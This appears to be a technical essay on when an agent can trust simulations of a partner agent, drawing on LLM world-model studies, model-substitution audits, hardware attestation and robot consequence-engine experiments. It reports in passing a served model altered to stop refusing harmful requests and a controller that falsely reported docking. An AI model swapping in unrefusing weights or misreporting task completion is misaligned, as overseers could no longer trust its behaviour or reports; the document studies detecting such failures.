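Many agents have no separate simulator and instead ask their own language model to predict the result of each action. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests what this adds in ALFWorld, where a planning program can compute the best action exactly. The model wrote a note predicting the result of each possible action. The same model then rated the actions given these notes, and the agent took the highest-rated one.

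Chen and Chen replaced the notes with various controls and kept everything else the same. The table shows how often three models picked the best of four actions in 1,590 separate decisions, and by how many percentage points each kind of note changed that rate.

| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| **Generic text of the same length** | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
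| **Purpose of the action, no prediction** | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| **Model's own simulation** | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| **Own simulations, swapped between actions** | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| **What would really happen** | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

True predictions helped the models and swapped ones hurt them, so the models clearly used the notes. But their own simulations made no significant difference. Llama-8B described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked, so its simulations repeated its mistakes. The two larger models recognised most impossible actions, but mainly those they already rated lowest. Simulations written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points because they contained information that Llama-8B lacked.

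The results were different over whole tasks. In 134 new games of up to 40 steps, Qwen-27B succeeded 81.3% of the time without notes and 90.3% with its own simulations. With true predictions it succeeded 88.8% of the time, about the same as with its own simulations. But when the agent followed a simulation that placed the object it needed somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time.

Chen and Chen attribute this to the length of the agent's history. After many steps, a note about an action brings together what the agent already knows about that action, such as which shelves it has searched. A note that merely repeated what the agent had last seen at a location raised success to 87.3%. This achieved two thirds of the gain from simulation without the model generating any extra text. For Gemma-31B, simulation raised success from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the gains from the simpler notes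 were not statistically significant. The study covers only one text environment and one-step simulations, so longer simulations may add more.

A preparer that uses its own model to simulate the new payment partner is in a similar position. If the model treats "failed" as meaning that no money has moved, the simulated partner probably will too. Running the partner's actual code is closer to the true predictions in the experiment, because it can reveal something the preparer doesn't know.

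The preparer should therefore count only the faults that a simulation would catch and cheaper methods would miss. Suppose a free reminder of how late the bank's past replies were helps the preparer spot 60% of harmful changes, and the simulation would raise this to 80%. At *p* = 2%, the extra 20 points are worth 0.2 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $80, so a $100 simulation is no longer worthwhile.

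## How far a simulation can be trusted to match the partner

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation shows what the partner will do in the real game. In practice, a simulation can be wrong even if the partner is honest and behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

A wrong simulation can be worse than none. In the earlier payment example, with a 10% chance of harm, simulating gains the preparer $355 on average. But suppose the possible harm is a double payment after a slow reply, and the imitation bank always replies at once. The simulation then never shows a double payment, so the preparer always cooperates and loses $1,200 on average. Without a simulation, it would have stopped and lost nothing.

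### Where mismatches come from

The most basic mistake is to simulate the wrong version. The partner's company might share a copy on Monday, correct the retry code on Wednesday and install the corrected version on Friday, without thinking the change worth mentioning.

Even a copy that runs the right program may lack the real partner's memory. After a year of work, the partner may have a note that one supplier's bank confirms payments a day late, so it waits before retrying. A fresh copy without that note would retry at once. The real partner may also have lost information that the copy still has. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, links drift in an agent's goals to context compaction, in which software shortens the agent's history and can silently erase parts of it. The copy may also lack the partner's tools. If it can't look up payments at the bank, its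 retries are poor evidence of what a partner that can would do.

The simulated surroundings are usually too simple, especially if they include people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

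*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were and challenging ones look harder. A preparer that simulated its suppliers this way might see them promptly return every duplicate payment, when a real supplier might say nothing and keep the money as credit.

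Third parties can also respond to the change. Suppose the partner serves 100 customers and the bank slows down. The new version retries timed-out requests for all of them, which slows the bank further and causes more requests to time out. A preparer that simulates only its own orders will see a few retries and a bank working normally.

Finally, small errors can lead a simulation into situations the real partner would never face. If the imitation bank wrongly reports that a large payment has failed, the simulated preparer issues it again and the simulated account runs short. The simulated partner then spends the rest of the run dealing with rejected payments. It may handle them exactly as the real partner would, but the real preparer learns nothing about how the partner would behave in an ordinary week.

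### Predicting what happens when others act too

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how much worse a simulator's predictions get when it lacks information about what others will do. They used records from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders and then carry them out at the same time. They also used trades from Polymarket, where people bet on future events by buying and selling shares.

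Ni and colleagues tested how well language models could predict the next Diplomacy board or the change in a Polymarket price over the next hour. Depending on the version of the task, the models knew either every actor's actions during that time or only those of the one actor they were helping. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each setting, and tested GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol without further training. The table shows how often each model got the whole Diplomacy board right.

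| | All players' orders known | One player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6-Luna** | 29.1% | 6.7% |
| **GPT-6-Sol** | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| **Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters** | 59.7% | 20.1% |
| **Qwen3, 8 billion parameters** | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| **Simple rule** | 51.1% | 7.7% |

The simple rule assumes that every known order succeeds and that nobody else acts. About half of the test cases were movement phases, in which players' units can block or support one another. When only one player's orders were known, the simple rule predicted 1.9% of these boards correctly, and no model did better.

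With more training data, the models learned the rules of the game but still often got the board wrong when given only one player's orders. After training on 320,000 examples, the larger Qwen3 model got 93.8% of boards right when given all the orders and 24.4% when given one player's. In movement phases, the figures were 87.7% and 1.9%.

A perfect model of the rules also did little to improve the predictions. Ni and colleagues had the larger Qwen3 model (trained on 20,000 examples) predict both the other players' orders and the next board, and it got 22.9% of boards right. Feeding its predicted orders into a program that applies the rules exactly raised the figure only to 23.4%. DipNet, a program trained on far more human games, was the best at predicting orders but got only 46% right. At that rate, ten independent predictions would all be correct about four times in 10,000. Messages between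 the players were little help, since a small model that could read them got 18.2% of boards right, compared with 18.3% for one that couldn't.

In Polymarket, hiding the other traders' orders reduced accuracy less. The larger Qwen3 model predicted the direction of the price correctly 65.5% of the time when it saw all the orders and 60.2% when it saw only one trader's. GPT-6-Sol's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 48.5%. The loss depended on who was moving the price. Knowing the other traders' orders improved the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy by about 22 percentage points when its own trader did nothing, but by only about one point when its own trader placed a large order.

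A simulation of the payment partner should likewise be more reliable when few others affect the result. On a quiet day, what happens to a late payment depends mainly on the partner and the bank, but during an overload it also depends on the bank's other customers.

### Plans that look better in simulation

An agent usually simulates to compare its options, so it needs to predict the effect of changing its own actions. Ni and colleagues tested this by replacing one player's orders and calculating the true result. When the replacement made no difference to the next board, the larger Qwen3 model still predicted a difference in 60% of cases if it didn't know the other players' orders, and in 29% if it did. Without those orders, the model may imagine the other players acting differently after the replacement.

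GPT-6-Sol predicted false differences more often when it knew all the orders (83% of cases, against 40%). Inconsistent answers to identical prompts were part of the problem. Its predictions agreed throughout in only three of 17 groups of repeated prompts. If the preparer simulates continuing and stopping only once each, it could mistake this inconsistency for an effect of its decision. The preparer should use the same bank delays in both simulations and repeat the comparison several times.

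Ni and colleagues tested whether simulated plans work in practice by having an agent play ten phases of Diplomacy against six opponents controlled by DipNet. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players try to capture, as it started with. In the real game, it succeeded 65.0% of the time. In games simulated by the smaller Qwen3 model, which had to predict the opponents' moves, it succeeded 82.8% of the time. But the orders from those simulated games succeeded only 41.2% of the time when replayed in the real game.

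The replay was a harsh test because the agent couldn't adjust its orders when the real board differed from the simulated one, but much of the problem came from the simulated opponents. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded 55.8% of the time in the simulation and 50.8% in the replay.

Comparing more options barely helped when the opponents' orders were unknown. In another test, the agent considered several sets of orders in each movement phase and played the one with the best predicted result. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent captured more supply centres as the number of options grew. With ten options, a Qwen3 model trained on 320,000 examples worked nearly as well as the real rules. When the same model wasn't given the opponents' orders, the predicted gain still rose with more options, but the agent actually gained almost nothing.

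The more options an agent compares in simulation, the more likely it is to find one whose simulated results are better than its real ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem in planning, where a planner can exploit a model's errors and choose a plan that would never work. The preparer could make this mistake if it simulated 50 combinations of order limits and waiting times and adopted the one with the fewest predicted double payments. It should try that combination on a few real orders before relying on the prediction.

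Simulated games were more useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained new agents to imitate the orders from successful games, with these results:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **1,000 real games** | 47.5% |
| **1,000 simulated games** | 43.0% |
| **1,000 real and 1,000 simulated games** | 53.5% |
| **2,000 real games** | 54.0% |
| **2,000 simulated games** | 47.5% |

Adding simulated games to real ones helped almost as much as adding more real games. The best new agent, which succeeded 59.5% of the time, started as a model trained to predict the game and then learned from 1,000 real games. Each agent was tested from only 200 starting positions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

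### Accurate steps and inaccurate runs

In a long simulation, each prediction usually becomes the starting point for the next. Ni and colleagues ran the larger Qwen3 model for five steps and scored its placement of individual units out of 100. Given every player's orders, the model scored 98 if it received the true board before each step and 94 if it had to continue from its own predictions. Given only one player's orders, it scored 87 and 55 respectively.

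*Imagine to Act* (2026) reports a similar decline in a model that generates the screens an app would show after each action. An automatic check accepted 84.6% of the simulated sequences at the first step, but only 9.3% reached the tenth step without a rejected screen. If each step had failed independently at the first step's rate, about 19% would have done so. *The Horizon Gap* describes independent errors as a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It suggests that long tasks tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

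*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested how errors spread by inserting a false fact into a simulation. The false fact persisted in a model that fed its predictions back into itself, but its effect faded in a model that predicted later states without this feedback.

How well a simulator predicts the partner's next action can be a poor guide to how well it works over longer runs. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model that predicts an agent's surroundings. Their one-step errors were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. When the agent used them to plan towards distant goals, it succeeded 80%, 14% and 26% of the time. The agent did worse with either of the two more accurate versions than it did by acting at random.

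In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) studied the same issue in groups of language-model agents. In 9,455 published runs, 32 agents repeatedly stated whether they agreed with a statement, and could be influenced by their neighbours in a network. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion, then used them to simulate the whole group for eight rounds from their own predictions.

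Including the neighbours' opinions improved one-step prediction in all 16 settings and, on average, improved forecasts of the group's opinion on new questions. But in one setting, the one-step error fell from 0.183 to 0.145 while the group forecast error rose from 0.421 to 0.531. A model that ignored the other agents had a higher one-step error (0.224) but a much lower group forecast error (0.171). Itkin chose this setting because the reversal was so clear, so it isn't typical. Adding the agents' past opinions improved one-step prediction in 15 of the 16 settings but had no clear effect on the group forecasts.

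One-step accuracy does limit how wrong a long simulation can be. Let *D* be the total one-step error, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Itkin uses a known result that the simulated average of any quantity differs from its true average by at most

*R* × √(*D*/2),

where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest values the quantity can take. When several agents act at once, *D* also includes any links between their choices that the model misses.

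For example, suppose a model of the payment partner gives each retry a 50% chance when the true chance is 52%. This adds about 0.0008 to *D* per decision, so *D* reaches 0.2 after 250 decisions. The simulated chance of a double payment could then be wrong by up to 32 percentage points. The actual error may be much smaller, but the preparer would have to check whole runs to be sure.

A more detailed model isn't always more accurate. In a later test with 24 new statements, Itkin's models were given three real rounds and then forecast the next three. For agents based on a Qwen model, one simple forecast used only the probability that an agent who now agrees will agree in the next round, and the same probability for an agent who now disagrees. Its squared error was about a tenth as large as that of a network model adjusted to the same three rounds. Itkin recommends deciding in advance which quantity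 to forecast, how far ahead and with what tolerance, and then comparing the results with simple baselines. The preparer could forecast the number of double payments per month and check whether its simulation predicts them better than last month's figure does.

Another precaution is to keep simulations short when the partner model is inaccurate. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized multi-agent cooperation via adaptive partner modeling*, trained agents partly on simulated partners. The less accurate a partner model was, the fewer steps the agent simulated with it before asking the real partner for its action. This method needed 28.5% less communication than the best alternative they tested.

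### What a runnable copy can settle

An agent that can run a copy of its partner with the right settings, memory and tools doesn't have to guess the partner's policy. If the partner is a language model whose answers vary, the agent can run the same case many times.

The preparer still has to guess which situations will arise, including the bank's delays, the suppliers' reactions and the other customers' orders. Ni and colleagues revealed either all the other players' orders or none, so their results don't show how much a copy of one player would help. In Diplomacy, such a copy would probably still leave most predicted boards wrong. It could help much more with payments, because the partner's retry rule directly determines whether the bank receives a second request.

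The preparer can also choose questions that depend less on other parties. To forecast next month's double payments, it needs to know how often the bank will be slow, but it can check which idempotency key the new version uses for a retry without forecasting anything. For questions that do depend on the bank, shadow running provides real delays. Qin and colleagues used it to find retry problems that their sandbox had missed.

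### Checking that the tested version is the one in use

A good simulation is of little use if the partner runs a different version from the one simulated. This happens often with language models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Simply comparing answers doesn't reliably reveal such changes, because an unchanged model can also give different answers by chance.

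Legitimate changes of settings make the comparison harder. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding services were running the models they claimed to run. With Qwen3.5-27B, three permitted configurations, such as switching reasoning off, changed the agent's behaviour more than three altered versions of the model did, including one that no longer refused harmful requests. When Lu and colleagues compared the service only with its default configuration, they wrongly accused an honest provider in 68.6% of audits. Collecting more data made false accusations more common, including in tests on other models.

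The method lists every permitted configuration, runs sample tasks in each, and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. This cut the rate of false accusations in the same case to 1.4%. Across 18 settings, the method distinguished nearly all substitutes from the claimed model, although it missed some blends of a model with its predecessor.

The preparer could ask its partner for a similar list and simulate every configuration on it. But Lu and colleagues test the model inside the auditor's own control code, so their method wouldn't detect a change to the payment partner's retry loop. To detect that, the preparer would need to test the partner's complete agent.

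A few test orders may also miss a version that handles only some of the work. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes audits for services that send part of their traffic to another model. An honest partner splits its orders in a similar way when it tries a new version on a few customers. If 5% of orders go to the other version, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test orders will reach it.

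Special hardware can provide stronger evidence through a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't read or change. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use one to test a model and sign a record of the result. The record includes a hash of the model, a short code that changes if the model does. The hardware later signs each of the model's replies together with the same hash, so a user can check that the tested model produced them.

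Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was 21.7 times as expensive as running the model on an ordinary graphics processor. They expect a production version with suitable graphics processors to be about five times as expensive. Users also have to trust the hardware maker.

The hash needs to cover more than the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a system that also measures the prompt template, the software that runs the model and settings that affect security. The system compares these measurements with a signed public list of approved versions. For the payment partner, the list should include the retry code, the skill files and the tool descriptions. If each payment confirmation carried a signed record of these, the preparer could stop sending orders as soon as anything on the list changed.

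An ordinary signed version record shows that the partner's company approved a particular file, but not that this file is handling the preparer's orders. Hardware evidence is stronger, but it covers only what the hardware measures. If the partner uses a model hosted by another company, the version record may contain only the model's name, and the other company could change the model without changing the name.

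A simulation may also fail to match the partner because it has different memories. Schnabl and colleagues start every session with an empty memory so that nothing is left over from earlier users. A payment partner that remembers past orders can't work this way, so two copies with the same hash may behave differently.

A hardware signature also doesn't make a weak test stronger. If the test used a simulated bank that never delayed a reply, the hardware would still correctly certify a pass.

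## What experiments with robots that simulate other robots found

Small laboratory robots are useful for testing simulation because an experimenter can give the simulated partner exactly the same program as the real one. This makes the remaining errors, such as those from noisy motors or badly measured positions, easier to study. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and several colleagues have built robots with what they call a consequence engine, which simulates the robots around them before they choose each move.

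### How the consequence engine works

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, used a consequence engine to steer a robot through a crowded corridor. It worked in a loop:

1. A motion-capture system reports where every robot is and which way it is facing.
2. For each place the robot could head for next, the engine simulates the robot going there. The simulation includes the walls and the other robots, which run copies of their real control code and so turn away from obstacles and from each other.
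3. Each action has a basic value, which is higher the better it serves the robot's goal. If another robot comes within 22 cm at any point in the simulation, the engine subtracts a penalty, typically 100 times the highest basic value.
4. The robot takes the action with the highest score.
5. About half a second later, the engine discards its predictions and starts again from the new positions.

The penalty is the same whether the danger is one second away or nine, and whether one robot comes too close or three do. A preparer that scored payment policies this way would penalise one double payment as much as a month of them.

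### The corridor experiment

The robot had to travel two metres along the corridor while five others drove around in it. For comparison, Blum and colleagues ran the robot without its consequence engine. It then drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors, which have a range of a few centimetres, detected something. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation. "Time in danger" is the share of the run in which another robot was within 22 cm.

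| | Real, without engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, without engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time in danger** | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| **Distance travelled** | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| **Run time** | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| **Simulations per cycle** | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

The engine made the real robot much safer, but the robot's path was 37% longer and its run took 61% longer. Its time in danger fell from roughly five seconds per run to less than one, so the longer run does not explain the fall in the percentage of time spent in danger.

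In the fully simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the engine's predictions and the "real" events, and danger almost disappeared. Differences between the simulator and the real robots therefore probably caused much of the 2% danger that remained in the physical runs. However, Blum and colleagues excluded the 10–20% of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or another robot.

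This is an early result, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of simulation. Without the engine, the robot could not detect another robot 22 cm away, so it could not keep that distance. With the engine, it received the others' positions from the motion-capture system. A robot that simply used those positions to steer away from anything nearby might also have been much safer, but the experiment did not include one.

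### A budget of 300 simulated seconds

The engine ran on a laptop and could simulate the corridor about 600 times faster than real time, or about 300 simulated seconds in each half-second cycle. At its top speed of 10 cm per second, the robot needed to look about ten seconds ahead to have a good chance of avoiding the others, so it could test about 30 actions per cycle.

To save time, Blum and colleagues gave the robot an attention area, smaller behind it than in front. The engine ignored destinations and robots outside this area, which helped cut the number of simulations to about nine per cycle. It also varied how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe prediction, it extended the next simulation of that action by 50%. After a dangerous one, it shortened the simulation by 20% and reran it immediately.

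The engine could test only single actions, each held for the whole simulated run, so it could reject a route that was safe as long as the robot turned off it in time. Testing sequences of actions would have taken too many simulations. If the robot could choose among 30 actions every half second for ten seconds, there would be 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Even testing every pair of successive actions would take 900 simulations.

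Language-model agents have a much tighter budget. Kapoor and Stroebl reported an average cost of $1.84 per run, so 30 runs for a single decision would cost about $55. The preparer could skip the orders that the retry rule can't affect, which would serve the same purpose as an attention area.

### How far ahead to look

Blum and colleagues tested the simulator's accuracy by letting six robots drive around for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the predictions. The typical error, as a share of the distance travelled, grew steadily with the length of the prediction. They attribute most of the error to the tracking system, whose coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about 3°, enough to misplace the end of a 2.2-metre wall by about 6 cm. The mistake in the starting data therefore probably mattered more than any in the model of the robots.

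Frequent updates kept these errors under control. As two robots approach each other, the engine has less of the future to predict and predicts it more accurately. The preparer has no such advantage once an order reaches the bank.

A robot can also look too far ahead. In a busy corridor, another robot will almost certainly come within 22 cm eventually, whatever the first one does. With no limit on the simulated time, every action would lead to danger. Each action would then receive the same penalty under the scoring rule above, so the simulations would no longer affect the choice. Blum and colleagues describe such a robot as effectively paralysed, and suggest giving less weight to distant dangers. In the experiment, the limited budget did this automatically, since the engine simulated no more than 15 seconds ahead.

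The same problem would arise if the preparer simulated a whole year of payments and rejected any version that paid twice. Suppose the old version pays twice for one order in 10,000 and the preparer sends 30,000 orders a year. The simulated year would then have a 95% chance of including at least one double payment, so even the old version would probably be rejected. The preparer should instead compare how often the two versions pay twice.

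### When both robots simulate

In the corridor experiment, only one robot had a consequence engine. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes an experiment in which two robots with engines approached each other head-on. Each engine's simulation had the other robot going straight unless it met an obstacle. In four runs out of five the robots passed without trouble, usually because one turned first and the other could respond. In the fifth, both turned at the same moment and blocked each other again, because each had wrongly predicted that the other would go straight. They repeated the sidestep, like two people meeting on a pavement, before they got past.

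Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), also by Winfield, reports that robots trying to pass each other reached an impasse in 10% to 20% of simulated trials. In one of these trials, the robots got past each other only at their fifth turns, and the team had not yet worked out what ended the impasse. Blum and colleagues had expected random noise to break the symmetry. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, give a rate of 20% for real robots.

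The payment agents could get stuck in a similar pattern. Suppose that after each failed payment, each agent expects the other to do what it did last time. If both waited last time, each expects the other to wait again, so both resend and the supplier gets paid twice. Next time, each expects the other to resend, so both wait and the supplier gets nothing. Giving each agent a model of the other's simulator wouldn't solve the problem, because both would then adjust for the other's prediction in the same way and still choose the same action.

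Robot designers still test for this kind of impasse. *Forecast-Driven MPC for Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) tests up to 16 robots in layouts designed to make them swerve back and forth. The robots in *LIVEPOINT* (2025) change speed when they detect a likely deadlock, to prevent it. In a symmetrical encounter between two robots, one must move at least twice as fast as the other to guarantee that the way clears. For payments, a fixed rule that only the preparer resends would break the symmetry more simply.

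Frequent simulation can also make an agent indecisive when its partners don't simulate. In another of Winfield's experiments, a robot tried to head off two others that were moving towards different danger zones. In three of five trials, it set out towards one and then switched to the other. It re-evaluated its choice about once a second, and nothing in its program made it stick to one. If the preparer repeated its simulation after every order, it might keep switching between the old and new versions, and each switch could leave a retry outstanding. It should keep to a decision for a set period unless it finds clear evidence of harm.

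### Proving that the engine chooses correctly

Even with perfect predictions, a robot can do harm if the program that uses them to choose an action has a fault. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking to look for such faults. In their scenario, a robot heads for a target while two humans may walk into a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it should get in a human's way if the human would otherwise fall. The program gives each predicted outcome a severity score of 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. It first selects the actions least harmful to the humans, then narrows these to the ones least harmful to the robot.

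Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could analyse and placed it in a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. They proved that the robot always reached its target, and that it kept a human out of the hole if it recognised the danger and had a safe path to that human. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They also calculated that one human never fell and the other fell with a probability of 72%.

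Those probabilities are weak evidence about physical robots. In an earlier experiment by Winfield and colleagues, in which robots played the humans, the rescuer saved at least one of the two in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The grid was much simpler than the real arena. For example, the robot could reach any square in one step.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions and used the model checker to assign every possible combination of four bad outcomes to them, for a total of 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. They proved similar results for the other outcomes, which confirmed that the engine followed the intended priorities.

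These proofs concern how the engine uses its predictions, and they hold even if the predictions are wrong. The preparer's developer could prove that it never chooses an option with a predicted double payment when another option has none, but the predictions would be only as accurate as the imitation bank. Dennis and colleagues add that their engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless-looking move will leave it with only bad choices. The designer also has to supply the priorities.

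### When a teammate's controller changes

The robots in these experiments had an easier task than the preparer. In the corridor, all the robots were the same type, and the engine had the exact code of the other five. That code did not change during a run, and none of the five had anything to gain by misleading the engine. The good predictions therefore show what simulation can do once the partner's policy is known, but not how to predict a new policy.

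Research on robot updates mostly concerns how to deliver them, as in *SwarmUpdate* (2025), or how to introduce them through shadow running and rollback, as in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). In one case, described in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024), researchers simulated a changed controller because of an accident. A group of robots was driving in a circle, each following the one in front, but a faulty robot kept losing sight of its neighbour and moving inwards, which broke up the circle. The researchers then gave one robot a different controller in simulation and found that the whole group could form a bull's-eye instead. Testing the changed robot alone would probably not have revealed this. However, the researchers were looking for new group patterns, not deciding whether to keep working with the changed robot.

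Simulating a partner can also help detect unannounced changes in its behaviour. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) cites a method by Millard that compares a robot's observed behaviour with a simulated model of it. A growing difference suggests a fault, but by then the robot is already misbehaving.

Winfield and Blackmore propose that one robot could describe a possible action aloud and another could run the description in its own simulator. This is close to simulating a partner's announced change, but they present it as an idea for future experiments. It also relies on both robots using words in the same way, which two payment agents don't do if they understand "failed" differently.

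Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Act*, use simulation to train robot arms that lift and pass objects together. During training, the system simulates each alternative action twice. In one run, the teammates react to the action. In the other, they repeat the commands they would have given if the arm had acted normally. Let *A* be the gain over the normal action in the first run, and *D* the gain in the second. The difference,

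*R* = *A* − *D*,

is the part of the gain that comes from the teammates' reactions. Waiting, for instance, may achieve nothing directly but give a partner time to finish its grasp.

The teammates' reactions changed which action was best in 108 of 180 test decisions, so an arm that ignored them would have chosen just as well in the other 72. The preparer could use similar pairs of runs to see when it needs a detailed model of its partner. Li and colleagues prove that taking reactions into account is certain to help if the possible gain is more than twice the largest error in the predicted payoffs. If the preparer could save $300 this way, its prediction errors would have to stay below $150 for that guarantee to hold.

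Once trained, the arms no longer run simulations. Each arm estimates the gain from a few alternatives and abandons its normal action only if an estimate is high enough. The table shows how different rules for making this choice performed in 120 simulated trials.

| Rule for departing from the normal action | Share of steps changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Never depart** | 0% | 80.8% |
| **Use the average prediction** | 98% | 42.5% |
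| **Use a cautious estimate** | 38% | 78.3% |
| **Cautious estimate, corrected for each action** | 18% | 89.2% |
| **Cautious estimate, corrected for all actions together** | 6% | 85.8% |

Following the average prediction nearly halved the success rate, probably because the arms kept giving up a good default for whichever alternative they had overestimated most. For the last rule, Li and colleagues compared the cautious estimates with the true gains in 24 other situations. They recorded the largest overestimate in each and subtracted the second-largest of these 24 figures from every later estimate. The arms then rarely changed course and succeeded slightly more often than with no changes. With physical arms, the rule raised successes from 33 to 37 out of 40. Both improvements could be due to chance, but the harm from trusting uncorrected predictions was too large for chance to explain.

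Li and colleagues trained the arms with teammates that followed a fixed policy, and left teammates whose policies change to future work. *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment* (2026) proposes that robot teams update a shared model when conditions change, then use it to re-evaluate their existing policies. This would apply to a new teammate, but it depends on learning an accurate model from limited experience.

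### Checking a controller against its neighbours' assumptions

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) starts from what the rest of a system needs from a new controller. It studies a simulated warehouse robot that has to reach a dock without coming within 40 cm of a worker. A language model supplies the program that sets the robot's speed and turning. The other parts stay the same, and they work properly only under certain conditions. The position estimator, for example, is guaranteed to be accurate at rest only if the robot turned no faster than 1 radian per second in the two seconds before stopping.

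A contract states what a part assumes and what it guarantees. Damera and colleagues calculate the contract for the new part from the others:

- It may assume that the system's surroundings behave as expected and that its neighbours keep their guarantees.
- It must achieve the system's goal and also respect its neighbours' assumptions.

People who write a task description by hand often leave out what the neighbours assume. In the payment case, the goal is to pay each invoice once, and the preparer assumes that its partner will not retry an order after reporting it as failed. The calculated contract would therefore forbid such a retry. The partner's new version would break that contract, and checking the retry code could reveal this.

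Damera and colleagues tested 384 controller designs against this contract and against one that stated only the goal and assumed perfect neighbours. The goal-only contract accepted 112 designs, of which 88 could break the safety rule when the neighbours performed as badly as their own contracts allowed. The calculated contract accepted only 12, all of which were safe under those conditions, but it must also have rejected at least half of the 24 safe designs that the goal-only contract accepted.

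Ordinary trials did not reveal which designs were unsafe. One of the unsafe designs kept the worker safe in all 30 standard runs. The team then searched for a difficult situation in which every neighbour still kept its guarantees. In that situation, the design broke the safety rule in 6 of 22 runs and once came within 14 cm of the worker. Another controller turned too fast before stopping, which made the position estimate wrong. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had docked when it was 26 cm away. This controller had passed every test that used perfect stand-ins for the neighbours.

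All of this took place inside one simulated robot, whose designers knew every part's contract. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to several agents, each of which may rely on the others' promises while keeping its own. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that rejects proposed changes to a robot team's plans if they would disturb protected commitments, but it doesn't check the robots' controllers. With a shared contract, the two payment companies could each check their own agent and keep its code private, but the preparer would have to trust its partner's check instead of its own simulation.

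## Partners that randomise or simulate back

The trust game between Alice and Bobble assumed that a simulation shows exactly what the partner will do, and that only Alice can run one. The first assumption can fail when the partner makes random choices, because the simulator may learn how likely each choice is but not which one the partner will make. Many language models pick each word at random from a range of likely ones. The second assumption fails when both agents can run each other's programs, because each simulation then contains another simulation.

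### A partner that makes random choices

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies a trust game in which a simulation reveals only the probabilities of the partner's actions. Bob asks Alice for $100,000, which his robot will invest. If she trusts him and the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If the robot defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If she declines, both get nothing. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000.

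If the robot cooperates with probability *x*, trusting it earns Alice an average of

20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) = 120*x* − 100,

which is positive when *x* is above 100/120, or about 83.3%.

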